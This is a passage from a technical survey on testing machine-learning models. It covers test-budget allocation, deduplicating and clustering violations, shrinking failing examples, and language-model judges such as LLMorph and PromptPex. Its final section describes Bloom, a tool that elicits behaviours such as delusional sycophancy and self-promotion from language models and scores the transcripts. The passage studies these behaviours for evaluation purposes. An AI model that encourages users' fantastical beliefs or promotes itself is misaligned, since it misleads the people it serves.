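The LaZ experiments all ran sequentially. Many neural networks process a large batch of inputs much faster than the same inputs one by one, so the results don't show how LaZ compares with a harness that uses batches. Such a harness could still skip unnecessary calls by running a batch of first calls and then a smaller batch of the second calls still needed.

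A 33% gain in speed also has a limited effect on the chance of finding rare violations. In the time NOMOS takes to run 5,000 tests, a tool that is 33% faster runs 6,650. If 0.01% of tests reveal a violation, the extra tests raise the chance of finding at least one from 39% to 49%.

### An equal share for every property

NOMOS gives every property the same number of tests, although violations of some properties take far more tests to find. In the COMPAS network, the first violation would appear after about eight tests on average for added misdemeanours and about 10,000 for added prior offences.

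Chi and colleagues give a formula for the number of violated requirements that a tester should expect to miss. If each test has probability qⱼ of exposing a violation of requirement j, then after k tests the expected number still undiscovered is

(1 − q₁)ᵏ + (1 − q₂)ᵏ + … + (1 − q_M)ᵏ

where M is the number of requirements. The published averages for COMPAS give rough values of q for the seven properties that the network violated. With k = 5,000, the sum is about 1.1, so a single run of all the harnesses would miss about one of the seven.

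The tester could instead spend the same 60,000 tests by running the properties in rotation and dropping each one at its first violation. At the same violation rates, each property that is never dropped receives about 9,300 tests. The expected number of missed properties falls to about 0.6, and the chance of catching the violation for added prior offences rises from 39% to about 60%.

Stopping at the first violation has two drawbacks. One violation shows that a property is false, but not how often it fails or whether several faults are involved. Violations can also be useful for training, and stopping early leaves the tester with only one. Christakis and colleagues trained LunarLander policies partly from starting positions that had produced violations. In ten pairs of training runs, they compared the policy with the fewest violations from each run. The policy trained this way had fewer violations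 in eight pairs and the same number in two.

The second drawback is that most of the tests go to properties that may never fail. In the COMPAS calculation, the five properties with no known violation would use about 46,000 of the 60,000 tests. Two of these properties concern whether a person has reoffended, a feature that barely affects the network's output, so their tests would probably find no violations.

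### Moving tests towards undecided properties

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, object to giving each requirement an equal share of the budget, because any budget set aside for a requirement that the system can't violate is wasted, and dividing a limited budget among many requirements may leave too little for each. Their tool, MORLOT, tests self-driving systems in a simulator, changing conditions such as the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles during a drive.

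MORLOT keeps a list of the requirements the system hasn't yet violated. It measures how close the drive is to violating each one, for example by the distance to the car in front, and favours changes that move the drive towards violating the closest one. In experiments that took more than 600 hours of computing, it found violations more effectively and efficiently than random search and two existing search methods.

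This approach needs a measure of how close a passing test came to violating the property. A COMPAS harness can't compute one if the network returns only "low", "medium" or "high", but it could if the network also returned its scores.

MORLOT also saves work by checking each drive against all the requirements at once. NOMOS runs a separate harness for each property, but the twelve COMPAS properties could share some calls. The model's output for an original record is the same for every property, so 13 calls per record, one on the original and one on each of the twelve altered copies, would replace 24. For 5,000 records, that is 65,000 calls instead of 120,000, if no altered copy fails its precondition.

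Other tools divide their budgets by simpler rules:

- *TATG* (2026), which generates tests for ordinary software, sets the size of each round in proportion to the number of objectives still open, within a minimum and a maximum. It stops when none remain or when recent rounds have achieved nothing new.
- *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) ignores requirements that it has already verified when it divides the next round. It gives priority to those likely to fail, because one failed requirement ends the process.
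- *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing* (2021) guarantees every part of a program a minimum amount of time and divides the rest according to how likely each part is to contain defects.

A guaranteed minimum number of tests per property would suit NOMOS well. Each COMPAS property could receive 1,000 tests, enough for a rough estimate of common violation rates, and the other 48,000 could go to the properties that had not yet failed.

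Chi and colleagues' formula could also set the budget in advance, but only if the tester knows the rates. For their ten systems, 9 to 13 random tests were enough to keep the expected number of undiscovered requirements at or below 0.1, but they first drew 256 other samples for each system to justify those budgets. That makes sense if the tester will reuse the estimates many times, but for a single run it takes far more samples than the tests themselves.

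### Moving tests towards failures

Some tools use a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results which ones work best. Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, use a related idea to choose which requirement to test next. To show that a system breaks at least one of its requirements, they concentrate on whichever seems easiest to break. This is sensible for their purpose, but it can leave requirements that are harder to break almost untested.

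*Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) uses a bandit to choose tests for image models. The tool, Tetraband, applies one of seven changes to each image, such as blurring or rotating it, and receives a reward whenever the model's output differs from its output on the original. Changes that have often caused failures therefore get more tests, whereas a policy of testing undecided properties would give them fewer.

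On an image classifier with 96.6% accuracy, the changes Tetraband chose reduced accuracy to 54.0%, while random choices reduced it only to 72.9%. But Tetraband took 0.1 seconds per image, and random choice took 0.06. In ten seconds, Tetraband would process 100 images and cause about 46 errors, while random choice would process about 167 images and cause about 45. Tetraband's advantage therefore almost disappears when the budget is measured in time. The advantage should shrink less for slower models, and for the object detector in the same study, Tetraband took only about 12% longer per image than random choice.

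Rewarding failures also favours bad properties. Turning the picture upside down altered the classifier's output most often, causing errors on 51% of images, but a classifier for ordinary photographs arguably doesn't need to recognise an upside-down car. A wrong property may fail more often than any reasonable one, and a bandit would then spend much of the budget on it.

### Predicting results instead of running the tests

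Properties about combined changes can quickly use up a testing budget because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change. Suppose an image model should cope with blur, contrast and changes of scale, each at one of five severities or absent. There are 6³ = 216 combinations, and running each one on 10,000 images takes 2.16 million model calls. A fourth kind of change, also with five severities, raises the number of combinations to 1,296.

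*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs only the combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results for the rest. With three kinds of change, there are 216 combinations: 1 with no change, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. TestifAI runs the 91 with at most two changes, which saves 58% of the model calls.

TestifAI trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that make a joint prediction, on the results of the 91 combinations and uses it to estimate the model's accuracy on the other 125. The simplest alternative is to multiply the accuracies for the individual changes. If the model is right on 90% of images with one change, 80% with another and 70% with a third, this method predicts that it will be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% with all three. The calculation assumes that the changes act independently, but they often interact. For example,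 a lane detector might work in fog and with motion blur but fail when both are present.

Arif and colleagues tested this on four image tasks and one language task, and checked the predictions by running every combination. They report an aggregate error below 7%. More than 90% of the errors for single combinations were within 10 percentage points, but that figure includes the 91 combinations the forest was trained on. The region where all three changes have severity 3 or higher is a harder check, because TestifAI had to predict all 27 of its combinations. The error in that region's average accuracy was 10.9 percentage points on the worst of the five tasks.

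TestifAI can also stop running a combination before it has used all the examples. It processes them in batches of 100 and stops when the accuracy is stable over several consecutive batches. Accuracy on a batch of 100 moves in steps of one percentage point and the permitted variation is less than half a point, so consecutive batches must have exactly the same score. Stopping early increased the savings to between 62% and 83% on the four image tasks but made no difference on the language task, which had only 1,000 examples.

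The number of model calls is a poor measure of running time for the handwritten digits task, where changing the images took about 77 times as long as running the small network on them. TestifAI still saves time there because it doesn't create images for the combinations it skips, but a faster way of changing the images would help much more than fewer model calls.

The predictions assume that the effect of three changes together can mostly be inferred from their effects in pairs. If a model fails only when three changes coincide, the training results won't show it. Arif and colleagues suggest reserving a small part of the budget for combinations of three when a tester suspects such an effect. In their experiments with four kinds of change, these extra results reduced the error. Very strong combinations may make an image unrecognisable even to people, in which case a low predicted accuracy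 doesn't indicate a fault.

A predicted accuracy also doesn't identify any particular image that the model gets wrong. The tester still has to run the model to obtain a violation that someone else can check, but can use the predictions to choose which untested combinations to try first.

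## Recording violations and telling duplicates apart

A violation is only useful to other people if they can repeat it. In an earlier example, four added felonies lowered a person's predicted risk from high to medium. A complete record of that violation would contain the following:

| Item | In the felony example | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Both versions of the person's record, with 3 and 7 felonies | Anyone can run the model on them without the harness |
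| Random choices | The row drawn from the dataset, the increase of 4 and the harness's seed | They show how the harness arrived at these inputs |
| Outputs | 2 (high) and 1 (medium) | They show whether a later run gives the same result |
| Property | The specification and its Python helper functions | A change to either can change the verdict |
| Model version | The model file and the versions of the libraries that run it | Retraining or a library update can change the outputs |

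Saving the inputs themselves is more reliable than saving only the seed. The seed would be the shortest record, and the harness can regenerate every test from it, but the same seed produces different people if someone deletes a row from the dataset or adds a random choice to the specification. For LunarLander, the record also needs the simulator version and the ten seeds that control the engine bursts.

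Saved outputs matter most when the model may answer differently next time, because its answers are partly random or because the company that runs it has replaced it. The version of NOMOS in *Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* stores every query and its output. Its random changes to programs sometimes produce the same input twice, and the harness then reuses the stored translation. This prevents a model with random outputs from giving two different translations of the same program during testing, but it also keeps the tests from revealing this inconsistency, which some users would want to know about.

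### What an equal hash means

NOMOS computes each violation's hash from all the random choices behind the inputs, which for the felony property are the row and the size of the increase. The harness treats violations with the same hash as duplicates and counts them once. Christakis and colleagues hash the choices instead of comparing the inputs because some inputs, such as the state of a game, are complicated objects. The rest of the input generation is deterministic, so the same choices always produce the same inputs.

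Different choices can also lead to the same inputs. The hotel-review rule adds the complaints from one review to another. If two guests complained only of a "noisy room", adding either complaint to a third review gives the model the same text. But the harness counts two violations because it drew two different reviews.

A more serious limitation is that the harness counts distinct failing tests, and many of these may come from the same fault. Suppose the network's predicted risk for a certain kind of person falls once the number of felonies exceeds 6. For someone with 3 felonies, adding any number from 4 to 10 then produces a violation with its own hash, so that person alone can account for seven violations. Similar people can add many more. The network's average of 42.9 distinct violations of the felony property could therefore come from a single fault or from about forty.

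The number of distinct tests is also smaller than the budget, because the harness can draw the same input more than once. In the blurred-digit property, if the blur always has the same strength, a test depends only on which of the 10,000 test images the harness draws. The chance that 5,000 draws all miss a particular image is (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.6065. The expected number of distinct tests is therefore

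10,000 × (1 − 0.6065) ≈ 3,935

Christakis and colleagues don't report the number of distinct tests, so the figure of about 3,935 is an estimate. They found an average of 22.4 distinct violations of this property, which should be compared with that figure rather than with 5,000. Each run left about 61% of the images untested. If violations are equally common among those, the whole test set contains about 57. A harness that went through the images in order would find every violation in 10,000 tests.

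The number of repeats also varies between properties. One hotel-review rule deletes the praise from a review, so each test depends on a single draw from about 17,000 reviews. At that size, 5,000 draws give about 4,330 distinct tests. Another rule adds praise, and if it draws two reviews, as the rule about complaints does, almost none of its tests will repeat because there are so many possible pairs. The deletion rule had slightly fewer distinct violations than the addition rule (861 against 876), but by this estimate a larger share of its distinct tests failed (20% against 18%).

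### Excluding violations already found

MLCheck's solver excludes the pairs it has already returned, but the next pair may be almost the same. Sharma and Wehrheim encountered this in the monotonicity tester that preceded MLCheck. In their banking example, the solver finds a customer whose loan falls from "high" to "medium" when the contract increases from 9 to 10. If they forbid a contract of 9, the solver returns 8, then 7, and so on. All these pairs cross the same boundary in the surrogate tree.

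They solve this by excluding branches of the tree instead of values. They trace the path that each of the two customers takes through the tree. For every comparison on these paths, they ask the solver for a violation in which that comparison has the opposite result. The first customer in the example has a contract below 10 and an income of at least 30, and the second has a contract of at least 10 and an income below 50. Reversing any of these four comparisons leaves no violation, so the solver returns nothing, which is correct because the tree breaks the rule in only one way.

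Sharma and Wehrheim compared the two methods by the share of generated tests that were violations in the real model. Reversing branches usually did at least as well as excluding values when the two customers could differ in any other feature, while excluding values usually did at least as well when their other features had to match. However, this measure counts every near-copy as a success, so it doesn't show which method finds more kinds of violation.

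### Grouping failures into faults

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code that a developer can correct to see which failures disappear. In *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) show how many failures a single fault can cause. They ran an existing test generator on three deep-learning compilers, which translate neural networks into efficient code for particular hardware. One researcher sorted the crash reports by root cause, and another checked the sorting.

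| Compiler | Crash reports | Defects | Share of reports from the most common defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVM | 127 | 4 | 64.6% |
| PyTorch Inductor | 49 | 3 | 81.6% |
| ONNX Runtime | 276 | 2 | 98.6% |

TVM has 127 reports from 4 defects, or about 32 reports per defect. But a developer who picks a report at random will usually pick one from a common defect. Feng and colleagues therefore average over reports instead of defects, which gives (82² + 23² + 19² + 3²) / 127 ≈ 60, so a TVM report shares its cause with 59 others on average. If duplicates had been identified by a hash of the random choices, nearly all 127 reports would probably have been counted as distinct.

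A neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, so testers estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, do this for image classifiers in five steps:

1. Collect all the images that the model mislabels, from both the training set and the test set.
2. Run them through VGG-16, an existing image-recognition network, and take 512 numbers that describe each image's content.
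3. Add two more numbers, one for the correct label and one for the model's wrong label.
4. Reduce the 514 numbers to fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together.
5. Find dense groups with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN and set aside the images that don't belong to any group.

Each group then counts as one fault. The number of failures per group varied widely between models:

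| Images | Model | Mislabelled images | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 85 |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 137 |
| Clothing | LeNet-4 | 6,793 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | 12-layer network | 2,880 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 3,575 | 177 |
| House numbers | LeNet-5 | 3,160 | 147 |

These fault counts depend partly on the settings of the two algorithms, so other reasonable settings could give different numbers. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose settings that produced dense, well-separated clusters, and also inspected charts of the features within clusters.

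Researchers now use this estimate to evaluate other tools. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (*CAFD*, 2026) rank unlabelled images by how likely a model is to mislabel them, so that people can label the most useful ones first. They argue that counting failures is misleading because one fault can cause many failures. By the clustering method, their three models have 319, 690 and 5,801 faults. On CIFAR-10, the first 100 images in their ranking revealed 75 faults, compared with 68 for the best rival method. Whether that difference matters depends on how closely the clusters correspond to faults.

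### Grouping by what happens inside the model

Clusters can also be based on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, use them to group failures in systems that combine a neural network with explicit reasoning, such as one that reads an image of a Sudoku and then solves it. Their search repeatedly changes a starting input in ways that should not change the correct answer. They first group failures that have the same starting input and the same wrong answer, then divide each group by the cosine similarity of the activations, which has a maximum of 1. A higher similarity threshold means failures must be more alike to share a cluster.

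The table compares two of their search methods, RCW and CSG, with TensorFuzz, the strongest of the older methods they tested.

| Method | All failures | Distinct pairs of starting input and wrong answer | Clusters at 0.95 | Clusters at 0.98 | Clusters at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | 27,940 | 5,610 | 5,910 | 6,210 | 6,590 |
| RCW | 74,506 | 10,719 | 10,982 | 11,508 | 12,021 |
| CSG | 74,003 | 11,311 | 11,659 | 12,058 | 12,638 |

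RCW found 2.7 times as many failures as TensorFuzz but only about 1.85 times as many clusters, so repeats account for part of its lead in failures. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the number of clusters by 8% to 12% for these three methods and barely changed the ratio between RCW and TensorFuzz.

The absolute numbers are less informative about faults. The method doesn't merge failures from different starting inputs, so a lower threshold could never reduce the count below the number of distinct pairs. If the network has trouble reading the digit 7 and this affects 50 starting puzzles, the method reports at least 50 clusters. Wen and colleagues call the clusters "distinct observed failure behaviors" and don't claim that each has a separate cause.

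### Whether one cluster is one fault

Aghababaeyan and colleagues make the stronger assumption that each cluster corresponds to a fault, and they tested it by retraining. If a model fails on the images in a cluster for the same reason, training it on some of them should correct its output on the others. For each of the ten largest clusters from each of the two CIFAR-10 models, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the original training data, retrained the model and tested it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times per cluster.

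The original models had mislabelled all of these images. After retraining, the 12-layer network correctly labelled 67% of the held-out images and ResNet20 labelled 69%, compared with 28% and 30% of images from the other clusters. The clusters therefore group failures that respond to the same training.

This is weaker evidence that the number of clusters equals the number of faults. If the algorithm had split one fault into two clusters, retraining on either should correct most of the other. But the published figure is an average over all the other clusters, so one high value would barely change it. The experiment also covered only 20 of the 364 clusters found for the two models. These were the largest, and smaller ones may be less reliable.

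There is also no baseline for the improvement of 28% to 30% on other clusters. Some of these images may have been borderline cases that any further training would have corrected. The held-out images may also include some used in retraining, because the clusters contained mislabelled training images and the researchers reused the whole training set. This overlap could raise the figures for the retrained cluster and the others.

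A deeper objection is that similar images may respond to the same training simply because they are similar. If a model calls many grey cats dogs, training it on more correctly labelled grey cats will probably help with the rest, whatever caused the original errors. The clustering also uses both the correct label and the model's wrong one, so it may partly be sorting failures by type of confusion, such as "cat labelled as dog", of which ten categories allow 90. Comparing the clusters with this simpler grouping would show how much the image features add.

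Better evidence comes from failures whose causes are known in advance. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) produced failures with realistic causes, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera. They compared 99 combinations of feature extraction, dimension reduction and clustering on six tasks, including detecting drowsy drivers and children left in cars. With the best combinations, on average 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared a cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes. The results remained good even when some causes accounted for less than 10% of the failures.

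The best combination also used a pretrained image network and UMAP, so these results support the general approach of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. But poor lighting is visible in a picture, so it is an easy cause to find from image features. The two percentages would also be high if the algorithm split each cause into several clusters, which would inflate a count of faults.

Splitting one cause across several clusters matters less to an engineer who wants to understand the failures than to a researcher who ranks testing tools by the number of clusters they reach. Attaoui and colleagues have engineers identify the cause by looking at the images in a cluster, and an earlier user study by the group found that five random images per cluster were enough. An engineer who does this will notice if two clusters both show dark photographs, but a researcher who only counts the clusters will not.

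The image-based method could work directly on violations of the blurred-digit rule, because each one is a mislabelled image. For the loan property, the features would have to describe both applicants, or one applicant and the change in income.

### Reducing a violation to a small example

When a test fails, property-based testers such as Hypothesis try simpler versions of the input to make the failure easier to understand. If a simpler version still fails, the tool continues from there. It stops when none of the simplifications it tries produces a failure.

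For the loan property, suppose the bank's model grants a loan to an applicant with four children and an income of 45 (in thousands) but denies it at an income of 70. A tester can narrow the gap by trying an income in the middle, which replaces the lower income if the model grants the loan and the higher one if it denies it. The new pair is still a violation.

| Income tried | Output | Remaining violation |
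|---|---|---|
| 57 | grant | 57 and 70 |
| 63 | deny | 57 and 63 |
| 60 | deny | 57 and 60 |
| 58 | grant | 58 and 60 |
| 59 | grant | 59 and 60 |

Five more model calls show that the decision changes at 60. The tester can then lower the number of children. If the violation disappears with three children, the reduced example suggests that the model wrongly denies loans to applicants who have at least four children and earn 60 or more.

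Reduction can also remove duplicates. A violation with incomes of 52 and 90 and four children might reduce to the same pair, 59 and 60, although its original hash was different. But a simplification can also turn a violation caused by one fault into a violation caused by another, and the tool would then treat the two faults as one.

For a list of numbers, "smaller" usually means fewer items and values closer to zero. This is a poor rule for loan applicants because it favours an age of 0 and no income. A better rule might be to find the smallest change to a real record that still breaks the property. Every simplified version must also meet the precondition.

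An image usually has to keep the same number of pixels, so a "smaller" example could mean one with fewer changed pixels, smaller changes to those pixels, or parts of the background replaced with a plain colour. For the blurred-digit rule, the reduced example could be the one with the weakest blur that leads to the right answer, which may show what detail in the sharp image misled the model.

A tester can shorten a text by deleting sentences and then words. If a violation of the hotel-review rule came from a long list of added complaints, the shortened text might contain only "My only complaint is that we had to go home", and the tester would immediately see that the rule was wrong. But deleting "not" from "not clean" reverses the meaning, so a person or another program has to check that the rule still applies to the shorter text.

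For LunarLander, a tester can reduce the 20 games to one round of two, in which the policy landed from the harder start and crashed from the easier one. That round is much easier to watch than the full set, but it is weaker evidence about the policy.

The smallest failing example may still be large. One PyTorch error that Feng and colleagues found occurs only when the input has at least 10,000 numbers, so a tool that shortened the input below that length would no longer trigger it.

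Feng and colleagues use reduced examples to stop their tool, Reprise, from finding the same defects again. For each known defect, they write a pattern by hand describing the conditions that trigger it. If a new test program is about to match a pattern, Reprise regenerates that part. This reduced crash reports from 254 to 25 on TVM and from 594 to 37 on PyTorch Inductor, although they ran each configuration only once.

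A NOMOS user could do something similar with a `requires` line. Once the problem with large families is clear, the user could limit the tests to applicants with fewer than four children to look for other violations. The line would also hide any unrelated violations among larger families, so the user should remove it after fixing the first problem.

### Training on recorded violations

Developers can also use recorded violations to improve a model, as Christakis and colleagues did in ten pairs of LunarLander training runs, each with one normal run and one guided run. Normal training starts each game from a random position. Guided training regularly stops to test the current policy, saves the starting positions that led to violations, and starts some of the later games from them.

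The share of games that start from saved positions increases over time, so that the policy practices mostly on violations late in training, when it can already land reasonably well. The algorithm selects recent violations more often but also returns to older ones, so that the policy doesn't lose what it learned from them.

| Measure | Normal training | Guided training | Pairs in which guided training did better |
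|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations in a run, averaged over ten runs | 16.7 | 10.9 | 8 of 10, with 2 ties |
| Highest reward in a run, averaged over ten runs | 206.7 | 229.1 | 9 of 10 |

The two measures can come from different policies in the same run. The reward matters because a policy that always crashes would never violate the property. In one normal run, the policy with the fewest violations had a reward of only 15, while a good policy scores over 200. Guided training usually found policies with higher rewards as well, so its lower violation counts don't seem to come from policies that crash more often.

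The study is small, with ten pairs of runs, one game and one training algorithm, but the results are unlikely to be due to chance. If guided training made no difference, it would win all eight untied pairs only about one time in 256.

The violations themselves may not have caused the improvement. If guided training drew on a fuzzer's pool of starting positions, as the main LunarLander tests did, its policies may have improved because they trained in more varied situations. A third group of training runs, starting from positions in the pool that had not led to violations, would separate the two explanations.

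## Rules in ordinary language, checked by another model

A program can check the loan property exactly because "income is higher and nothing else has changed" is a comparison of numbers. When the model under test reads and writes text, the property is usually a sentence, such as "a paraphrased question should get the same answer" or "the reply should contain only the tag". No short program can tell whether two questions or two answers mean the same thing, so the tester has to use a less exact check, usually a similarity score or another language model.

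Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use the rule that a number and its negative have the same square to explain how testing arithmetic differs from testing language. A program can negate a number and compare two squares without error, so a false alarm can only mean that the rule is wrong. In language, a correct rule can still produce a false alarm, because the paraphrase may have changed the meaning or the comparison may have missed that two differently worded answers agree.

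### A question about a glacier

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni's tool LLMorph (*LLMORPH*, 2026) needs a model, a task, a list of unlabelled texts and one or more metamorphic relations. In one example, GPT-4o has to answer a question from a short passage, and the relation is that adding random spaces to the input should not change the answer.

The passage is "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque." The question, in slightly broken English, asks which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original input and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces. The answers differ, so LLMorph records a violation without determining which one is right.

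The right answer is "unknown", because the passage doesn't mention anything that glaciers make. Cho and colleagues add that cirques form glaciers and not the reverse, but this is wrong, since glaciers carve cirques. The answer "cirque" is true, and its only fault is that it breaks the instruction to use only the passage. Someone judging the two outputs from general knowledge could easily have faulted the wrong one.

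Each relation in LLMorph has a transformation, a comparison and, in some cases, validity checks. Ordinary code makes simple changes, such as adding spaces or a random sentence, while a language model makes harder ones, such as paraphrases. The validity checks work like a precondition, and LLMorph discards any test that fails them. Some checks concern the outputs, so LLMorph may have to call the model under test before discarding a test, whereas a NOMOS harness never has to.

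The comparison depends on the task. Labels such as "neutral" must match exactly, while numerical scores may differ by up to 0.1. For free text, a small language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and LLMorph computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. By default, it treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4. A pair that scores 0.6 is neither, so it fails both relations that require equivalent answers and relations that require different ones.

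Cho and colleagues began with a single threshold of 0.6 and chose the final values after inspecting pairs of outputs. They used separate thresholds to reduce false positives, but both changes make the tool stricter. For example, two answers with a similarity of 0.7 satisfy "same answer" at a threshold of 0.6 but violate it at 0.8.

### How many of the violations were real

The researchers collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on four tasks: answering questions from a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. The models were GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2, a variant of Mixtral 8x7B. None of them is current, so the results are better evidence about the method than about the models people use now.

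On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The rate was close to 0% for several relations but 80% for one that swaps the two parties in a one-way relationship and expects the opposite answer. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%).

Cho and colleagues then inspected 937 violations by hand (the paper also gives the number as 967). About 62% were real, and the share of false positives ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. They drew three violations from almost every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed often. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the share of real violations among all of the roughly 99,000.

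| Source of the false positive | Example |
|---|---|
| The transformation changed too much | A relation about misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile |
| The comparison missed an agreement | One answer was "unknown" and the other said the same in different words |
| Several answers were right | "Son" and "successor" both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I |

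Faulty transformations were the most common cause. Rerunning the test doesn't remove these errors, because the model receives the same garbled question each time.

LLMorph didn't use the four datasets' labels, but the researchers did, to compare them with the relations as test oracles. The model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of tests. The relation failed in only about a quarter of these, probably because a model that gets a question wrong often gives the same wrong answer to a slightly altered version. In 11% of all tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right. Some of these failures are false positives, but the rest are errors on the altered input, which the labels alone would have missed.

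### Rules that a model extracts from a prompt

Users of LLMorph pick relations from a list, while *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from the prompt the developer has already written. It focuses on prompts that are part of a larger program, where other code has to read the model's output. In the paper's main example, the prompt supplies a sentence and one word from it, and asks for the word's part of speech as a short tag. The prompt includes the instruction "Return only the part of speech tag."

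PromptPex, which the researchers revised in 2026, works in six steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the prompt and writes an input specification. Here, the input must be a natural-language sentence and a single word from it.
2. GPT-5 writes output rules that someone could check without seeing the input, for example that the output must contain only the tag and no other text.
3. It writes an inverse of each rule, for example that the output must contain the tag and the full name of the part of speech.
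4. For each rule and each inverse, it writes test inputs that meet the input specification. One inverse rule led to a test of the word "Play", which can take more than one tag.
5. PromptPex runs the prompt with each test input on the models under test.
6. A second model, o4-mini, reads the prompt and the output and returns "compliant" or "non-compliant" with an explanation.

The input specification is a precondition and the output rules are postconditions, but both are written in English. The developer can edit them before the tests run.

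The judge in the last step isn't given the test input, so it can check the form of an answer but not whether the answer is right. A model that tagged every word as a noun would comply with the prompt, much as a lender that rejects every applicant satisfies the loan property.

Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues compared PromptPex with a baseline in which GPT-5 wrote varied and demanding tests directly from the prompt, without first extracting rules. They used 22 prompts and four models that newer ones have since replaced (gpt-oss, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B). On every model, the PromptPex tests produced more non-compliant outputs on average than the baseline tests, with the largest advantage on gpt-oss, the strongest of the four. Tests from inverse rules also produced more non-compliance than tests from the original rules on every model.

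This comparison counts each "non-compliant" verdict as a success for the test. PromptPex looks for borderline inputs, and their outputs may be harder to judge as well as to get right, so some of its lead could come from the judge's mistakes. The researchers didn't report how often people agreed with the judge.

They also found that nearly all the tests were valid, but the judge measured validity against the input specification that GPT-5 had written, and people might disagree in some cases. For example, the researchers describe made-up words as outside the permitted input for the tagging prompt, but later praise a test containing the invented word "shenative" for staying within it.

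A judge found that 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Many of the exceptions came from a prompt that asks for the category of a news article but doesn't specify whether an article can have two categories or whether the model may explain its choice. GPT-5 added a rule that the output must be only the category name. If the developer would have accepted an explanation, the tests of this rule check a requirement the developer didn't have.

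The invented rule still helps a developer who reads it, because it exposes the gap. Reading the rules also helps with the tagging prompt, which is ambiguous. "Return only the part of speech tag" could forbid just the word "noun" in place of the tag, or also an explanation after the tag, and different models interpreted it differently. A developer who sees the ambiguity can rewrite the prompt before running any tests.

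The researchers also tried to avoid using the judge by turning the extracted specifications into ordinary code and generating up to 100 random inputs per prompt with Hypothesis. This failed for prompts with open-ended outputs. For example, when a prompt asks for a clearer version of a paragraph, code can check that the rewrite keeps the names but not that it keeps the meaning.

### Tests from a description of a behaviour

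Some properties are too vague even for a list of output rules. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released a tool called Bloom in December 2025 for measuring behaviours such as "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's fantastical beliefs. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, some example conversations. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages, each carried out by a language model:

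- **Understanding:** the model expands the description into a detailed account of the behaviour and how it might appear.
- **Ideation:** it invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, including the user's situation and the instructions to the model under test.
- **Rollout:** it plays the user, and any software tools involved, in a conversation with the model under test. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or when it reaches a maximum length.
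- **Judgment:** it scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. A further model then writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. It is a violation rate for scenarios that Bloom generated, so it doesn't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour. The rate also depends on which model plays the user. One test used a model instructed to become more and more peppy during a conversation. Its average score was about 1 point higher than the ordinary model's when GPT-5 played the user, and about 6 points higher when other models did.

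To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Anthropic's announcement includes the Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the transcripts:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
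| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The comparison favours the Claude models because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting those models' mistakes. It still shows that a tester can't assume a capable model will be a good judge of a new task, but it doesn't show that o4-mini was a poor judge for PromptPex, where it read short outputs and gave yes-or-no verdicts.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate elicitation rate. If a judge scored every transcript two points higher than a person would, it could still rank them correctly, but it would push many of them over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on the low and high ones.

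A second check tested whether Bloom could distinguish models instructed to display ten unusual behaviours from the same models without the instructions. Bloom succeeded for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The check was fairly easy because the instructions used the same description of the behaviour that Bloom received, so the models misbehaved in the form the judge was looking for. A fault that arises in training may be less obvious.

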